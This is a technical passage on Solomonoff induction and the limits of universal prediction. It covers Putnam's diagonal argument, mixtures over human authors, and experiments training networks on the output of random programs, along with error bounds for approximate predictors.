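No program can compute M's forecasts. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal method for inductive reasoning. Putnam wanted such a method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, but he showed that no method can meet both conditions.

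For every computable predictor of binary sequences, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. A program can produce this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the symbols so far and adding the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or heads if there is a tie. The predictor therefore gives the symbol that occurs a probability of at most 1/2 at every step, so it loses at least one bit each time.

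(A program that can only approximate the probabilities might never recognise an exact tie. It can instead choose any symbol whose probability it has confirmed to be below 0.51. The predictor then loses at least 0.97 bits per symbol, and the argument still works.)

For the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, the argument produces a very simple sequence. The first toss is a tie, so it is heads. The mixture then gives heads a probability of 3/4, so the next toss is tails, which restores the tie. The sequence therefore alternates between heads and tails forever. The mixture never learns this pattern because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order.

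The sequence built against a predictor p takes at most K(p) bits to describe, plus a constant for the extra instructions. M's total loss on it is therefore at most about K(p) bits. If p has a 10,000-bit program, p loses at least a million bits over the first million symbols, while M loses only about 10,000. The same argument applies to any computable latent-concept mixture, so its loss can exceed M's by any amount.

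It also shows that M is not computable. If it were, a program could build a computable sequence on which M loses about one bit per symbol forever. But M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite.

### How complex a good predictor must be

A less ambitious aim is to predict all the sequences that have short programs. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a computable predictor must be to do this. In his setting, the predictor outputs a single symbol at each step, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It has unlimited time, memory and data.

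By Putnam's construction, every predictor fails on some sequence that is at most a constant more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits.

Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size exists. Among the programs of up to n bits, some number h print forever. The predictor stores h and runs all the programs until h of them have printed enough symbols. It then predicts using the first program whose output agrees with the data. The predictor eventually excludes programs that stop printing, and enough data rules out every wrong program that remains. Storing h takes about n bits. But there is no general method for finding h, so the proof does not provide a way to build the predictor.

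A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that is all 0s after some point, even if the first million bits are random. Legg's limit applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

Another of his results makes the limit less worrying in practice. If some program takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the n-th symbol of a sequence, for all large n, then one simple, fixed predictor can learn that sequence. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute, and no ordinary process would generate them. But the simple predictor is also far too slow to use, and Legg's lower limit reappears when the definition of complexity includes running time.

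Legg also proves that any consistent formal system has a threshold such that, for any complexity n above it, no proof can show that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, and then output the predictor. The search program would need to contain only n and the rules of the system, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which the lower limit on a predictor's complexity rules out. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, without deriving the figure. If he is right, tests are the only way to assess very general predictors, and no number of tests can cover every sequence.

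### Whether M is a universal method

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory does not give a universal method of prediction. He distinguishes two claims one might make for M. The first is that M is *reliable*, meaning that its forecasts converge to the truth on every computable source. The second is that M is *optimal*, meaning that it predicts nearly as well as any possible method, even in a world that no program can simulate. Optimality is attractive because it requires no assumption about nature. But M is not computable, so it is not itself a possible method if the possible methods are the computable ones.

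M belongs to Levin's larger class, the semi-computable semimeasures, and dominates all of them, which seems to solve this problem. Sterkenburg objects that M(x) is semi-computable but the forecasts are not. A forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can move up or down as the estimates of both numbers rise.

His proof is another version of the diagonal argument. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. One could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program confirms that the next 1 has a probability above 1/2, writing a 0 instead, and repeating. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and M would learn it. The whole sequence is computable, yet M gives a probability above 1/2 to the wrong symbol infinitely often, which contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences.

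A program can still produce estimates of each forecast that eventually settle on the right value, but they may move away from it first, and nobody can tell when they have settled. Anyone using M would have to stop at some point and act on the current estimate. If they use a computable rule to decide when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies. Without a computable rule, nobody can carry out the method. Allowing a wider range of methods does not help either, because the diagonal argument applies again at every higher level of uncomputability.

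Sterkenburg points out that if one claims only that M is reliable, and not that it is optimal, a plain mixture over the computable sources would do just as well. This mixture is no more usable than M, but its forecasts are ordinary probabilities and it makes a more natural assumption about the data. He concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

This is a convincing argument against calling M a method, but it doesn't affect the mathematical results about M, including the error bound and the comparison with latent-concept mixtures. Those results are enough to make M a useful standard of comparison, as long as nobody claims to have a machine that meets it.

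### Approximating M

Solomonoff and Hutter defend M as a standard that real systems can approximate. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction, and Hutter lists ordinary file compressors among the crude approximations already in use. A more direct way to approximate M is to limit the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, then raise the limits as more computing power becomes available.

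Sterkenburg objects that this ideal gives little guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a reference machine on which it counts as an approximation of M. Every computable predictor also fails on some computable sequence, however closely it approximates M, so it lacks the property that made M attractive. In his view, the advice to approximate M amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

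He also cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. Supporters of the theory answer the objection that M depends on the reference machine by saying that forecasts from different machines converge as data accumulate, and they answer the objection that M is not computable by saying that programs can approximate it. But the forecasts of two computable approximations need not converge. For example, one might have limits so tight that it only counts heads and tails, while another also includes the rule that they alternate. On an alternating sequence, the first will stay near 1/2 forever and the second will approach certainty. Someone who relies on approximations therefore cannot also appeal to convergence to show that the choice of machine is unimportant.

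Li and Teng offer a partial defence. Their average-case bound applies to a predictor whose log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, and they extend it to cases where the tasks change after training. If no task becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the error is at most of order log C + C · η. With η at a thousandth of a bit, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 10 + 1 when C is a thousand and about 20 + 1,000 when C is a million.

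For Solomonoff's mixture, this defence works only up to a given sequence length. Li and Teng's bound implies that a predictor within a fixed η of the mixture at every length has finite total error on every computable source. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor achieves this, so every computable predictor's gap from the mixture must grow without limit as sequences get longer. For prompts up to a fixed length, there are only finitely many forecasts, and running all programs for long enough brings each one as close to the mixture's as desired, although no general method can determine how long is enough.

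## Mixtures over human authors, and whether they are universal

Solomonoff's class contains every computable source, and most of them have nothing to do with language. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so one could instead use a class with one source for each kind of author. Given the start of a document, a model would infer what kind of person probably wrote it and predict what that person would write next. One argument is that such a mixture is as general as Solomonoff's, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any procedure a computer can.

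### Authors as sources

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the statements that contradict each other. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article lists ten statements that its single author believes.

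Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small LSTM on them without author labels. Of the articles that the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. This may be the highest accuracy possible. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of taking the first five statements from the same set. Exact Bayesian inference would then misclassify one article in 48, for an accuracy of 97.9%.

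For real text, Andreas replaces the sets of statements with beliefs B and desires D, which lead an author to form an intention I and then to produce an utterance U. The probability of a text is

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I)

summed over all beliefs, desires and intentions. This is a mixture in which p(B, D) is an author's prior weight and the other two factors define the source. Drawing words one at a time from the mixture gives the same distribution of texts as picking an author first and letting that author write. A model can therefore write as one consistent author without choosing the author in advance.

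Real networks learn some attributes of authors. Andreas cites a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the text the network wrote. He also cites a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans whose questions invite common misconceptions. About 38% of a model's answers were truthful with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts supplied the facts in question, so the results are consistent with the model shifting weight between kinds of authors. But the professor prompt also stated the aim of answering truthfully, so a model that simply follows instructions might have improved too.

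The fit is far from perfect. One passage by GPT-3 contains a contradiction that no author with consistent beliefs would write. The narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she always made it for them when they were a child.

### What counts as one author

An author could be a person over a whole lifetime, or a person on one occasion with a particular mood and aim. For ten billion equally weighted people, the penalty log(1/w) is about 33 bits. If each person counts as a thousand equally weighted authors, one for each occasion, it rises to about 43 bits. The forecasts stay the same if each person's source is the average over their occasions, because the mixture is the same sum with its terms grouped differently. The finer division gives a bound with a larger penalty, but the bound compares the mixture with a member that fits the document better.

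Many documents also have several voices. In a forum thread, specifying two independently chosen authors takes twice as many bits as specifying one, and the model also has to predict who writes next. The characters in a novel have aims that the novelist doesn't share, so it is unclear whether to treat the novelist, the character or some combination as the source.

The way traits combine has a larger effect, because it changes the forecasts. Twenty yes-or-no traits describe about a million kinds of authors, and forty describe about a trillion. That is more than the number of people who have ever lived, so most of these combinations belong to nobody. A list of real authors gives those combinations no weight, whereas a class with independent traits gives each one the product of its traits' probabilities. Three traits that each occur in one author in a thousand would have a joint weight of one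 in a billion, a penalty of about 30 bits. Language models can often sensibly continue a prompt containing a one-sentence description of such a person, such as a medieval beekeeper who writes computer programs. This favours the class with independent traits.

But an author's traits can't all be independent. Andreas imagines a text that begins by arguing that rutabagas are sentient. Predicting the rest requires knowing what else such a person is likely to believe, and if beliefs were independent, this one would provide no information about the others. The class also needs a rule for how traits jointly affect each word, since knowing how physicists write and how poets write does not determine how a physicist writes poems. Andreas describes a language model as a "smoothed version" of the distribution of human text, but this does not specify how much weight the smoothing gives to authors who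 never existed. Without these details, the author mixture has no definite error bound.

### Text that records more than its author could predict

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that text also records things its author could not have predicted. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a news story depends on the day's events.

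His simplest example is a line that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a reader who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. If each prime is 1,000 bits long, a predictor that cannot factor the product and treats all primes of that length as equally likely loses about 990 bits on the first prime. A predictor that knows the author's exact distribution loses at most about one bit, because only two primes divide the product and it only has to predict which comes first.

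Authors never have to do the division that turns probabilities of whole texts into forecasts, so the exact mixture over authors can forecast far better than any of them could.

Results sections and news stories also widen the class. To give the right probabilities for a reported measurement, an author's source must include the probabilities of the possible measurements, so it must model the laboratory. Yudkowsky cites a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes behind it. A class that meets this standard must cover any process that someone might observe and write about.

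In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, several readers agree that predicting human text rewards abilities beyond the human level. Some object that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a particular network will achieve, because its size and design limit it. This seems right, since a network that can't factor large numbers will learn only that the digits look random. Another reader notes that developers now also train models on synthetic data, so a class of human authors no longer covers all the training text.

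### A universal author

The fact that people can carry out any procedure does not make the author mixture universal. Prior weight reflects what authors write, and an ability that nobody uses adds nothing to it. The argument works better with a single, rather eccentric author. Suppose someone tosses a coin to get a random string of bits, runs the string as a program on a universal machine and writes down the output without explanation. If this author has unlimited time, the corresponding source is Solomonoff's mixture M. With prior weight w(u) for this author, dominance gives

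ξ_A(x) ≥ w(u) · M(x), for every sequence x

where ξ_A is the author mixture. Its regret against any computable source ν is then at most about log(1/w(u)) + K(ν) bits.

The first term is only 40 bits even if just one document in a trillion comes from this author. In the other direction, the earlier rough estimate was that M could lose 2.8 trillion bits more than a language model with 175 billion parameters.

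The author can produce text with the right distribution by tossing coins and running the machine, without computing M's forecasts, which no program can do. The difference in difficulty between writing and predicting is even greater here than for the products of primes.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, states the principle for any class of programs. Let C be a class of machines that turn random bits into text, so that each machine defines a source, and let m_C be their mixture. Suppose that another class D contains one machine u that reads the number of any machine in C and then imitates that machine. Then

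m_D(x) ≥ w(u) · m_C(x), for every text x

This is dominance applied to the single member u. When u receives random bits, it uses the first few to pick a machine from C and the rest to run that machine. The source of u is therefore m_C, with weights that depend on how u numbers the machines.

D therefore doesn't need to contain each member of C individually, and C doesn't need to contain every program. C could be the class of all programs that run in polynomial time, for example. Bloem's machines print a finite text and stop, which suits documents better than Solomonoff's infinite sequences. Bloem shows that the main guarantee for sequential prediction still holds.

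### What the simulation costs

The universal author has to exist, or at least have positive weight. If this author wrote one document in a trillion, a training set of a billion documents would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. The exact mixture would still give the author weight, but the network would almost certainly not be trained on any of the author's texts. Li and Teng's bound would then allow an error on the order of one billion on those texts, even for a network within a thousandth of a bit of the optimum.

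Real authors also choose their programs for a reason. If the author runs program p with probability q(p), the penalty for that program is

log(1/w(u)) + log(1/q(p))

Human taste tightens the bound for popular programs. If one published output in a thousand consisted of the digits of π, the second term would be about 10 bits, probably less than the length of the program. Taste cannot do this for most programs, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits and their average probability cannot exceed 2^(−100), however the author chooses among them. A program that nobody would ever run has zero weight, so its bound is infinite.

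Running time sets a harder limit. An author who computed one step every second for fifty years would complete about 1.6 billion steps. A computer performing a billion steps per second would complete about 1.6 billion billion in the same time. Bloem notes that anyone who tries to sample from the universal distribution has limited patience, and so really samples from a machine with a time limit. His lemma still applies, but C now contains only the programs that finish in time.

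Several authors might share a computation, each doing one step and passing the result to the next. Bloem analyses a similar process in which randomly chosen neural networks repeatedly transform a text. If a random network computes f, one step of a universal machine, with probability p(f), then n networks in a row all do so with probability p(f)ⁿ, so the bound on extra loss grows by log(1/p(f)) bits with every step. Even if half of all networks performed the step correctly, a computation of 1,000 steps would add 1,000 bits to the bound. The bound is finite for any fixed number of steps, but no single constant holds for every number of steps.

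People also make mistakes. Suppose a program has only one possible output and the author copies each symbol correctly with probability 0.999. The author's source then loses log(1/0.999) bits on each symbol of the correct text, or about 14 bits over 10,000 symbols and 1,443 bits over a million. The total grows without limit. The forecasts are still good, since each is off by only 0.001. For binary symbols, the squared errors add up to about 2 over a million symbols.

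Mistakes in the intermediate steps are worse than mistakes in copying, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. If each symbol takes 1,000 steps and each step has a 0.001 chance of going wrong, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 1.44 bits per symbol, which is more than the one bit per symbol that uniform guessing loses on binary text.

Here are the costs of a 100-bit random program with binary output that finishes in time and needs no error-prone working:

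| Cost | 100 symbols | 10,000 symbols | 1,000,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's weight of one in a trillion | 40 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Choice of program by coin tosses | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Copying with an error rate of 0.001 | 0.1 bits | 14 bits | 1,443 bits |
| Total | 140 bits | 154 bits | 1,583 bits |
| Loss from guessing uniformly | 100 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

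The guarantee is worthless for 100 symbols and quite strong for 10,000.

The extra loss from copying is smaller if the class includes authors who copy more carefully. If their error rates range down to zero, with the weights of the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, the extra loss on a text without errors is at most about 8 bits for 10,000 symbols and 11 bits for a million. People who copy by hand can't reach arbitrarily low error rates, but they can avoid nearly all mistakes by pasting the output of a computer, which then does all the simulating. Andreas acknowledges in a footnote that training text includes the products of automated processes, which no author intended to communicate. The simulation argument is strongest for these documents, in which the human author matters least.

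### Running a program on request

Language models can run programs supplied in the prompt. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They used a *Lag system*, a simple kind of computer whose memory is a queue of symbols. At each step it looks up the first two symbols in a table of rules, adds one or two symbols to the end of the queue, and deletes the first symbol in the queue.

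Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They put all the rules into the model's system prompt and confirmed that it applied every one correctly. Each step depends only on the next two symbols in the queue, so the model never needs the whole queue as input. With 100 symbols in memory, moving one place to the right on the Turing machine's tape takes about a million calls to the model.

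In a related result, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer of fixed size, which they designed by hand, can compute any computable function if the prompt contains a suitable program. The programs use seven kinds of instruction, which move along two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction or halt. To be universal, the network has to write out its steps as it goes. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and does not show that training would produce such a network.

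These results are about *computational universality*, a network's ability to run any program given in its prompt. A universal prior is different because it has to give weight to a program even when the prompt contains only the program's output. For example, a network that runs any program in its prompt but otherwise gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each is computationally universal. It doesn't implement a universal prior, because on a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, its loss stays at one bit per toss.

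In a more extreme case, Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a lookup table that uses at most the three preceding symbols, can simulate any Turing machine if the model writes to the same kind of queue. Such a fixed table cannot learn a new rule from examples.

The product rule for probabilities shows where the difference lies. For a document that gives a program π and then its output x,

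ξ(πx) = ξ(π) · ξ(x | π)

A model that follows programs well makes the last factor large, but a universal prior requires a lower bound on ξ(x), the probability of a document that opens with the output and never shows the program. One could build a universal author from such a model by having it write a random program, run it and publish only the output. The model's predictions would not match that author's unless its training text included enough such documents.

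Following the program correctly does not guarantee low log loss either. The Gemini experiment always took the model's most probable token, regardless of its probability. If the model gave each correct symbol a probability of 0.9, its log loss over 10,000 symbols would still be about 1,520 bits, even with the program in its prompt.

### A person as the reference machine

A person could also serve as the reference machine. Online discussions of Solomonoff's theory have imagined someone in an empty room with an endless notebook, who reads instructions in English and writes down a record of observations. If this person lives forever and follows instructions without mistakes, the setup is a universal machine, because the instructions can include any computer program. The weights then depend on the length of the instructions, and a program has weight even if nobody chooses to run it. The other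 drawbacks of using a person don't arise because this one is imaginary.

Some strange explanations are very short in English. "The woman at the end of the street is a witch, and she did it" takes far fewer symbols in English than in a programming language, where women, streets and witches would have to be defined. But an explanation gets weight only for the exact observations the person would write down after reading it. A video of a walk through a building contains much ordinary detail, and the sentence about the witch predicts none of it. Adding that detail to the instructions would make them long again. The sentence works best for rare, odd events, where a person who understood it could fill in most of the record.

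A more serious objection is that a brain already contains what its owner has learned, so it is closer to a posterior than to a prior. Using it to judge old evidence counts that evidence twice. If past observations favour one theory by ten to one and the brain already reflects this, counting them again gives a hundred to one. The problem does not arise with new observations, and there the brain's knowledge is an advantage. Similarly, an author mixture learned from existing text is a sensible starting point for a new prompt, but its success on the text it was learned from is not independent evidence for it.

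### How much universality remains

Putnam's diagonal argument shows why human authors cannot carry out every procedure in the sense that the simulation argument needs. If authors have limited time and some program can compute their mixture ξ_A, Putnam's construction turns the mixture's forecasts into a binary sequence on which the mixture loses at least one bit per symbol. The instructions for writing this sequence are short, and a patient person could apparently follow them.

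No author in the class can write the sequence correctly for long. If an author of weight w were certain to do so, dominance would limit the mixture's total loss on the sequence to log(1/w). An author with a weight of one in a trillion can therefore be certain to get at most the first 39 symbols right. Computing each symbol also requires a sum over all the authors in the class, which is more work than any of them has time for. Authors with unlimited time could escape this limit, but their mixture could then include M, and the argument's assumption that a program can compute ξ_A might fail.

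A restricted form of universality survives. It covers the programs that people would choose to run, and could finish running, in order to publish the output. For a program p with only one possible output, the author mixture's total loss on n symbols of that output is at most

log(1/w(u)) + log(1/q(p)) + n · log(1/(1 − ε))

where ε is the rate of copying errors, close to zero for pasted text. This is universality relative to a class, as in Bloem's lemma.

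The class probably includes the rules behind many few-shot tasks, such as reversing a word or sorting a list, because people often write programs for them. The prompt still has to contain enough evidence to overcome the penalty, which is about 50 bits if the author has a weight of one in a trillion and the program one in a thousand. Ten reversed words of four random letters carry up to 188 bits of evidence for the rule, which is more than enough, while ten yes-or-no labels carry at most 10 bits, which is too little.

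Developers can reduce the penalty by adding the output of random programs to the training data. If one document in ten came from a universal author with a time limit, the author's part of the penalty would fall from 40 bits to about 3. In experiments, Bloem trained a network entirely on text from random computations.

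## Networks trained on the output of random programs

No program can compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture M, but a computer can sample from a limited version of it by generating a random program, running it for a fixed number of steps and keeping its output. A network trained on enough of these samples should predict as the limited mixture does, without anyone adding up the probabilities of all the programs.

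Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks on the output of random programs, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Their hypothesis class is broader than a short list of topics but narrower than the set of all programs.

### A universal machine with limits

Grau-Moya and colleagues built BrainPhoque, a variant of the toy programming language Brainf*ck. Its memory is a row of cells holding numbers from 0 to 16. It has seven instructions: move one cell left, move one cell right, add one, subtract one, open a loop, close a loop, and print. The machine picks each instruction at random when it first reaches that point in the program, and it skips unmatched loop endings, so every program is valid. The seven instructions are equally likely, so each one divides a program's prior weight by 7, or about 2.8 bits. For example, "add one, open a loop, print, close the loop"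 prints 1s forever and has a weight of 1/2,401.

Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps, used 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. These limits remove terms from the sum that defines M, so the limited mixture never gives a sequence more probability than M does. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the limited mixture rises to M as the limits go to infinity, and that a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of the mixture for any fixed limits.

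At the limits used in the experiments, the class is much narrower than "universal" suggests. A program that prints all 256 symbols averages fewer than four steps per symbol, which leaves little time for calculation. The experiments also left out the instruction that reads random bits, so each program has only one possible output, and the class does not include a biased coin.

Training also covers only the shortest programs directly. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. A particular nine-instruction program has about one chance in 40 million of being drawn each time, so it should appear once or twice. A particular twenty-instruction program has about one chance in a billion of appearing anywhere in the training data. Other programs with the same output improve these odds, but for most longer programs the network has to generalise from shorter ones.

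Only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything interesting, meaning anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that the mixture stays universal under other computable rules for choosing instructions, as long as every program has a positive probability that shrinks to zero as the program gets longer. They fitted such a rule to the few outputs that were neither too short, too repetitive nor too complex. This raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%, but the paper's networks had already been trained on the original samples.

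### How well the networks predicted

Grau-Moya and colleagues compared transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and two recurrent designs with extra memory, each in three sizes. The largest transformer had 4.7 million parameters. They also trained separate networks of the same designs on two other kinds of data.

The first was a collection of Markov sources, for which the exact Bayesian mixture is practical to compute. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of those bits matter can depend on their values. The exact mixture, known as *context tree weighting*, averages over all ways of dividing the past into contexts (up to 24 bits long in this experiment) and uses a Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture within each context.

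Context tree weighting can learn that heads and tails alternate, which the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture alone never does. Specifying the two contexts, "after heads" and "after tails", takes 3 bits, and learning the outcome in each takes at most 4.5 bits over 256 tosses, so the total is at most about 12 bits. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched the exact mixture's performance. This is good evidence that ordinary training can closely approximate a very large mixture, at least when its members share a simple structure.

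The second kind of data came from 15 formal-language tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Among networks trained on all 15 tasks at once, larger ones did better, and the largest transformer did best.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact mixture to compare the networks with on random programs. Instead, they took the program behind each sequence, deleted its redundant instructions and used its weight to calculate an upper bound on the mixture's log loss. For a program of 20 instructions, the bound is 56 bits. Every kind of network had a lower average loss than the bound, without seeing the programs. But the exact mixture's loss would also be lower, because many programs print the same sequence. The comparison therefore shows that the networks learned a lot about the programs' output, but not how close they came to the mixture.

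The networks trained on random programs were then tested on the other two kinds of data without further training. Transformers transferred best to the formal-language tasks, but the gain in accuracy over random guessing was small. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that random programs contain enough reusable patterns to help with these tasks. That seems fair, but a small gain falls far short of the guarantee for M, which covers every computable source. The gain was probably small partly because the programs ran for only a short time, and a program has to move back and forth along its memory to reverse a string.

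Sequence length was another limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers' predictions became much worse soon after the 256th symbol, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences. Unlike the mixture's error bound, which holds at every length, training loss measures error only at the lengths that occur in training.

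### Random networks in place of random programs

Bloem replaced the random programs with random neural networks, which graphics processors can run quickly. At each step, his method creates an LSTM with random weights and uses it to turn a batch of stored sequences into new ones. The new sequences go back into the store, where a later LSTM may transform them again. The store starts with noise and sequences that repeat one character, and the method adds more of both throughout training. Some training sequences have therefore passed through one random network and others through many.

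He trained transformers of 16 to 34 layers on about 20 million such sequences, each with 512 characters from an alphabet of 256. He then measured how well they predicted text they had never trained on, including Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and Linux source code. The characters had no fixed meaning in training, so the transformers had to infer which ones were common, and in what order, from the few hundred characters before each prediction.

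The networks did better on every dataset than uniform guessing, which loses 8 bits per character. Bloem also compared them with a Markov model fitted to the same context, using the best settings for each dataset. The networks did substantially better than the Markov model on real text and code, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The networks did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial datasets.

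In one of those datasets, each example is six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse order. A perfect predictor would lose half a bit per character. The context holds more than forty examples, with about 250 bits of evidence for the rule, but the networks did not learn it. Few-shot prompts in ordinary use contain far less evidence. Either the rule has an extremely small weight in Bloem's training mixture, or the networks' predictions are far from the mixture's on this kind of text.

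Together, the two results suggest that the networks learned approximate statistical patterns, such as a character that is common early in a text staying common later. Natural text has many such patterns, whereas reversal is an exact rule. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for his experiments, because the sequences have a fixed length and few of them pass through a long chain of networks.

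Bloem also tried generating training data with the machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues, raising its limits by factors of 10, 50 and 250. The random LSTMs gave better results. He suggests that the LSTMs may do more computation in the same running time, or that their output may happen to be more like natural language.

Pretraining on random computations also sped up later training. When then trained on Wikipedia or Linux code, the pretrained network reached about the same loss as one trained from scratch, but with roughly a million fewer sequences. The pretrained network also kept most of its ability on other kinds of text. This saving excludes the 20 million random sequences used for pretraining, so pretraining reduces total training only if the network is reused for many later tasks. At a higher learning rate, both networks reached exactly the same loss, although training was sometimes unstable.

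### What a small average error can hide

All these networks only approximate the mixtures that generated their training data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), by Genewein and colleagues, describes this kind of training as learning to compress data, and names imperfect training as an open problem for the Bayesian account. Li and Teng took up that problem. For a predictor whose average total log loss is within η bits of the mixture's, they prove that on a source of weight w

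total expected squared error ≤ 1.1 · ( log(1/w) + η/w )

The second term comes from dominance. If the source produces an opening with probability p, the training mixture produces it with probability at least w · p. A mistake after that opening therefore adds at least w times as much to the average training loss as it adds to the average loss on the source. If mistakes add at most η bits to the average training loss, they can add up to about η/w bits to the loss on the source.

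Li and Teng's bad case with a rare opening uses up this budget. For binary sequences, it works as follows:

- Take a source that always prints the same sequence, and choose an opening of that sequence. Let q be the probability of the opening under the mixture. By dominance, q is at least w.
- Leave the mixture's forecasts alone except after this opening. There, replace the next N forecasts along the sequence with 1/2.
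- A training sequence reaches each altered forecast with probability at most q, and the alteration costs at most one bit on average when it does. The total cost is at most q · N, so the predictor can alter η/q forecasts (rounded down) and stay within its budget.
- On the source itself, the opening always occurs. Each blind guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, a quarter for each symbol.

Suppose η is 0.01 bits. The table compares a source of weight 2⁻⁵ with one of weight 2⁻³⁰, assuming that the opening is as rare as dominance allows:

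| | Weight 2⁻⁵ | Weight 2⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit for the exact mixture | 3.5 | 21 |
| Error limit for the approximate predictor | 5.8 | 11.8 million |
| Blind guesses within the budget | 0 | 10.7 million |
| Error from those guesses | 0 | 5.4 million |

This construction does not work for the first source, because a single blind guess would add more error than the limit allows in total. For the second source, the limit does not constrain predictions on prompts of ordinary length. One forecast can add at most 2 to the squared error, so the predictor could be as wrong as possible for nearly six million symbols without exceeding the limit.

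Allowing only 0.01 bits of extra loss over a whole sequence is also strict. A network with an extra loss of 0.01 bits on each of 256 symbols has an η of 2.56, which raises the limit for the source of weight 2⁻⁵ from 5.8 to about 95.

After the opening, the posterior weight of the source is w/q. When q is close to w, this weight is close to 1, so the exact mixture would have almost identified the source. An approximate predictor with excellent training loss can still fail at this point, even though the prompt contains all the evidence a Bayesian predictor needs.

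For Solomonoff's mixture, Li and Teng find suitable openings by taking a string that has no description shorter than itself and following it with zeros forever. No source in the class has both a high weight and a high probability of producing the string, so the string's probability under the mixture is about as low as the weight of the source that continues it with zeros. The predictor in the construction would then guess blindly through a long run of zeros.

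### Averages over tasks and over families of tasks

None of this has much effect on the average over the training mixture. The mixture's forecast is an average of its members' forecasts, so the members' average squared distance from any other forecast equals their average squared distance from the mixture's forecast plus the squared distance between that other forecast and the mixture's. For example, if two equally weighted members give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the mixture gives 0.4. A network that gives 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.05 for heads, of which 0.04 comes from the disagreement between the members and 0.01 from the difference between the network and the mixture.

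Adding up these departures gives Li and Teng's limit on the average, (ln 2) · η, which is about 0.007 when η is 0.01. The 5.4 million in the table fits within this limit because the source makes up only about a billionth of the training data, so it adds about 0.005 to the average.

The limit that Li and Teng prove for changes in the mix of tasks also applies to families of tasks, where it depends on the family's combined weight. Suppose that about a million tasks each have weight 2⁻³⁰, for a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The network could fail completely on one of them, but its average excess error over the family, compared with a mixture over that family alone, is at most about 28.

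The worst case is less worrying in practice than it looks in the table. It requires a predictor that fails after one particular opening but works normally after similar ones. Real networks use the same parameters for all their forecasts, so their failures probably tend to affect many related tasks together, as with the transformers beyond 256 symbols. Such widespread failures have a greater effect on training loss, provided that the tasks occur in training.

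The theorem also gives a reason to add important tasks to the training data. If a tenth of the training sequences come from a chosen family, and η is still 0.01, the average excess error on that family is at most about 3.2, however rare the family was originally. On the original mixture, which supplies the other nine tenths, it is at most about 0.2. The same calculation covers fine-tuning that mixes new tasks with old training data. The calculation assumes that the network gets as close to the new mixture as it did to the original, which may be harder if the added tasks are difficult.

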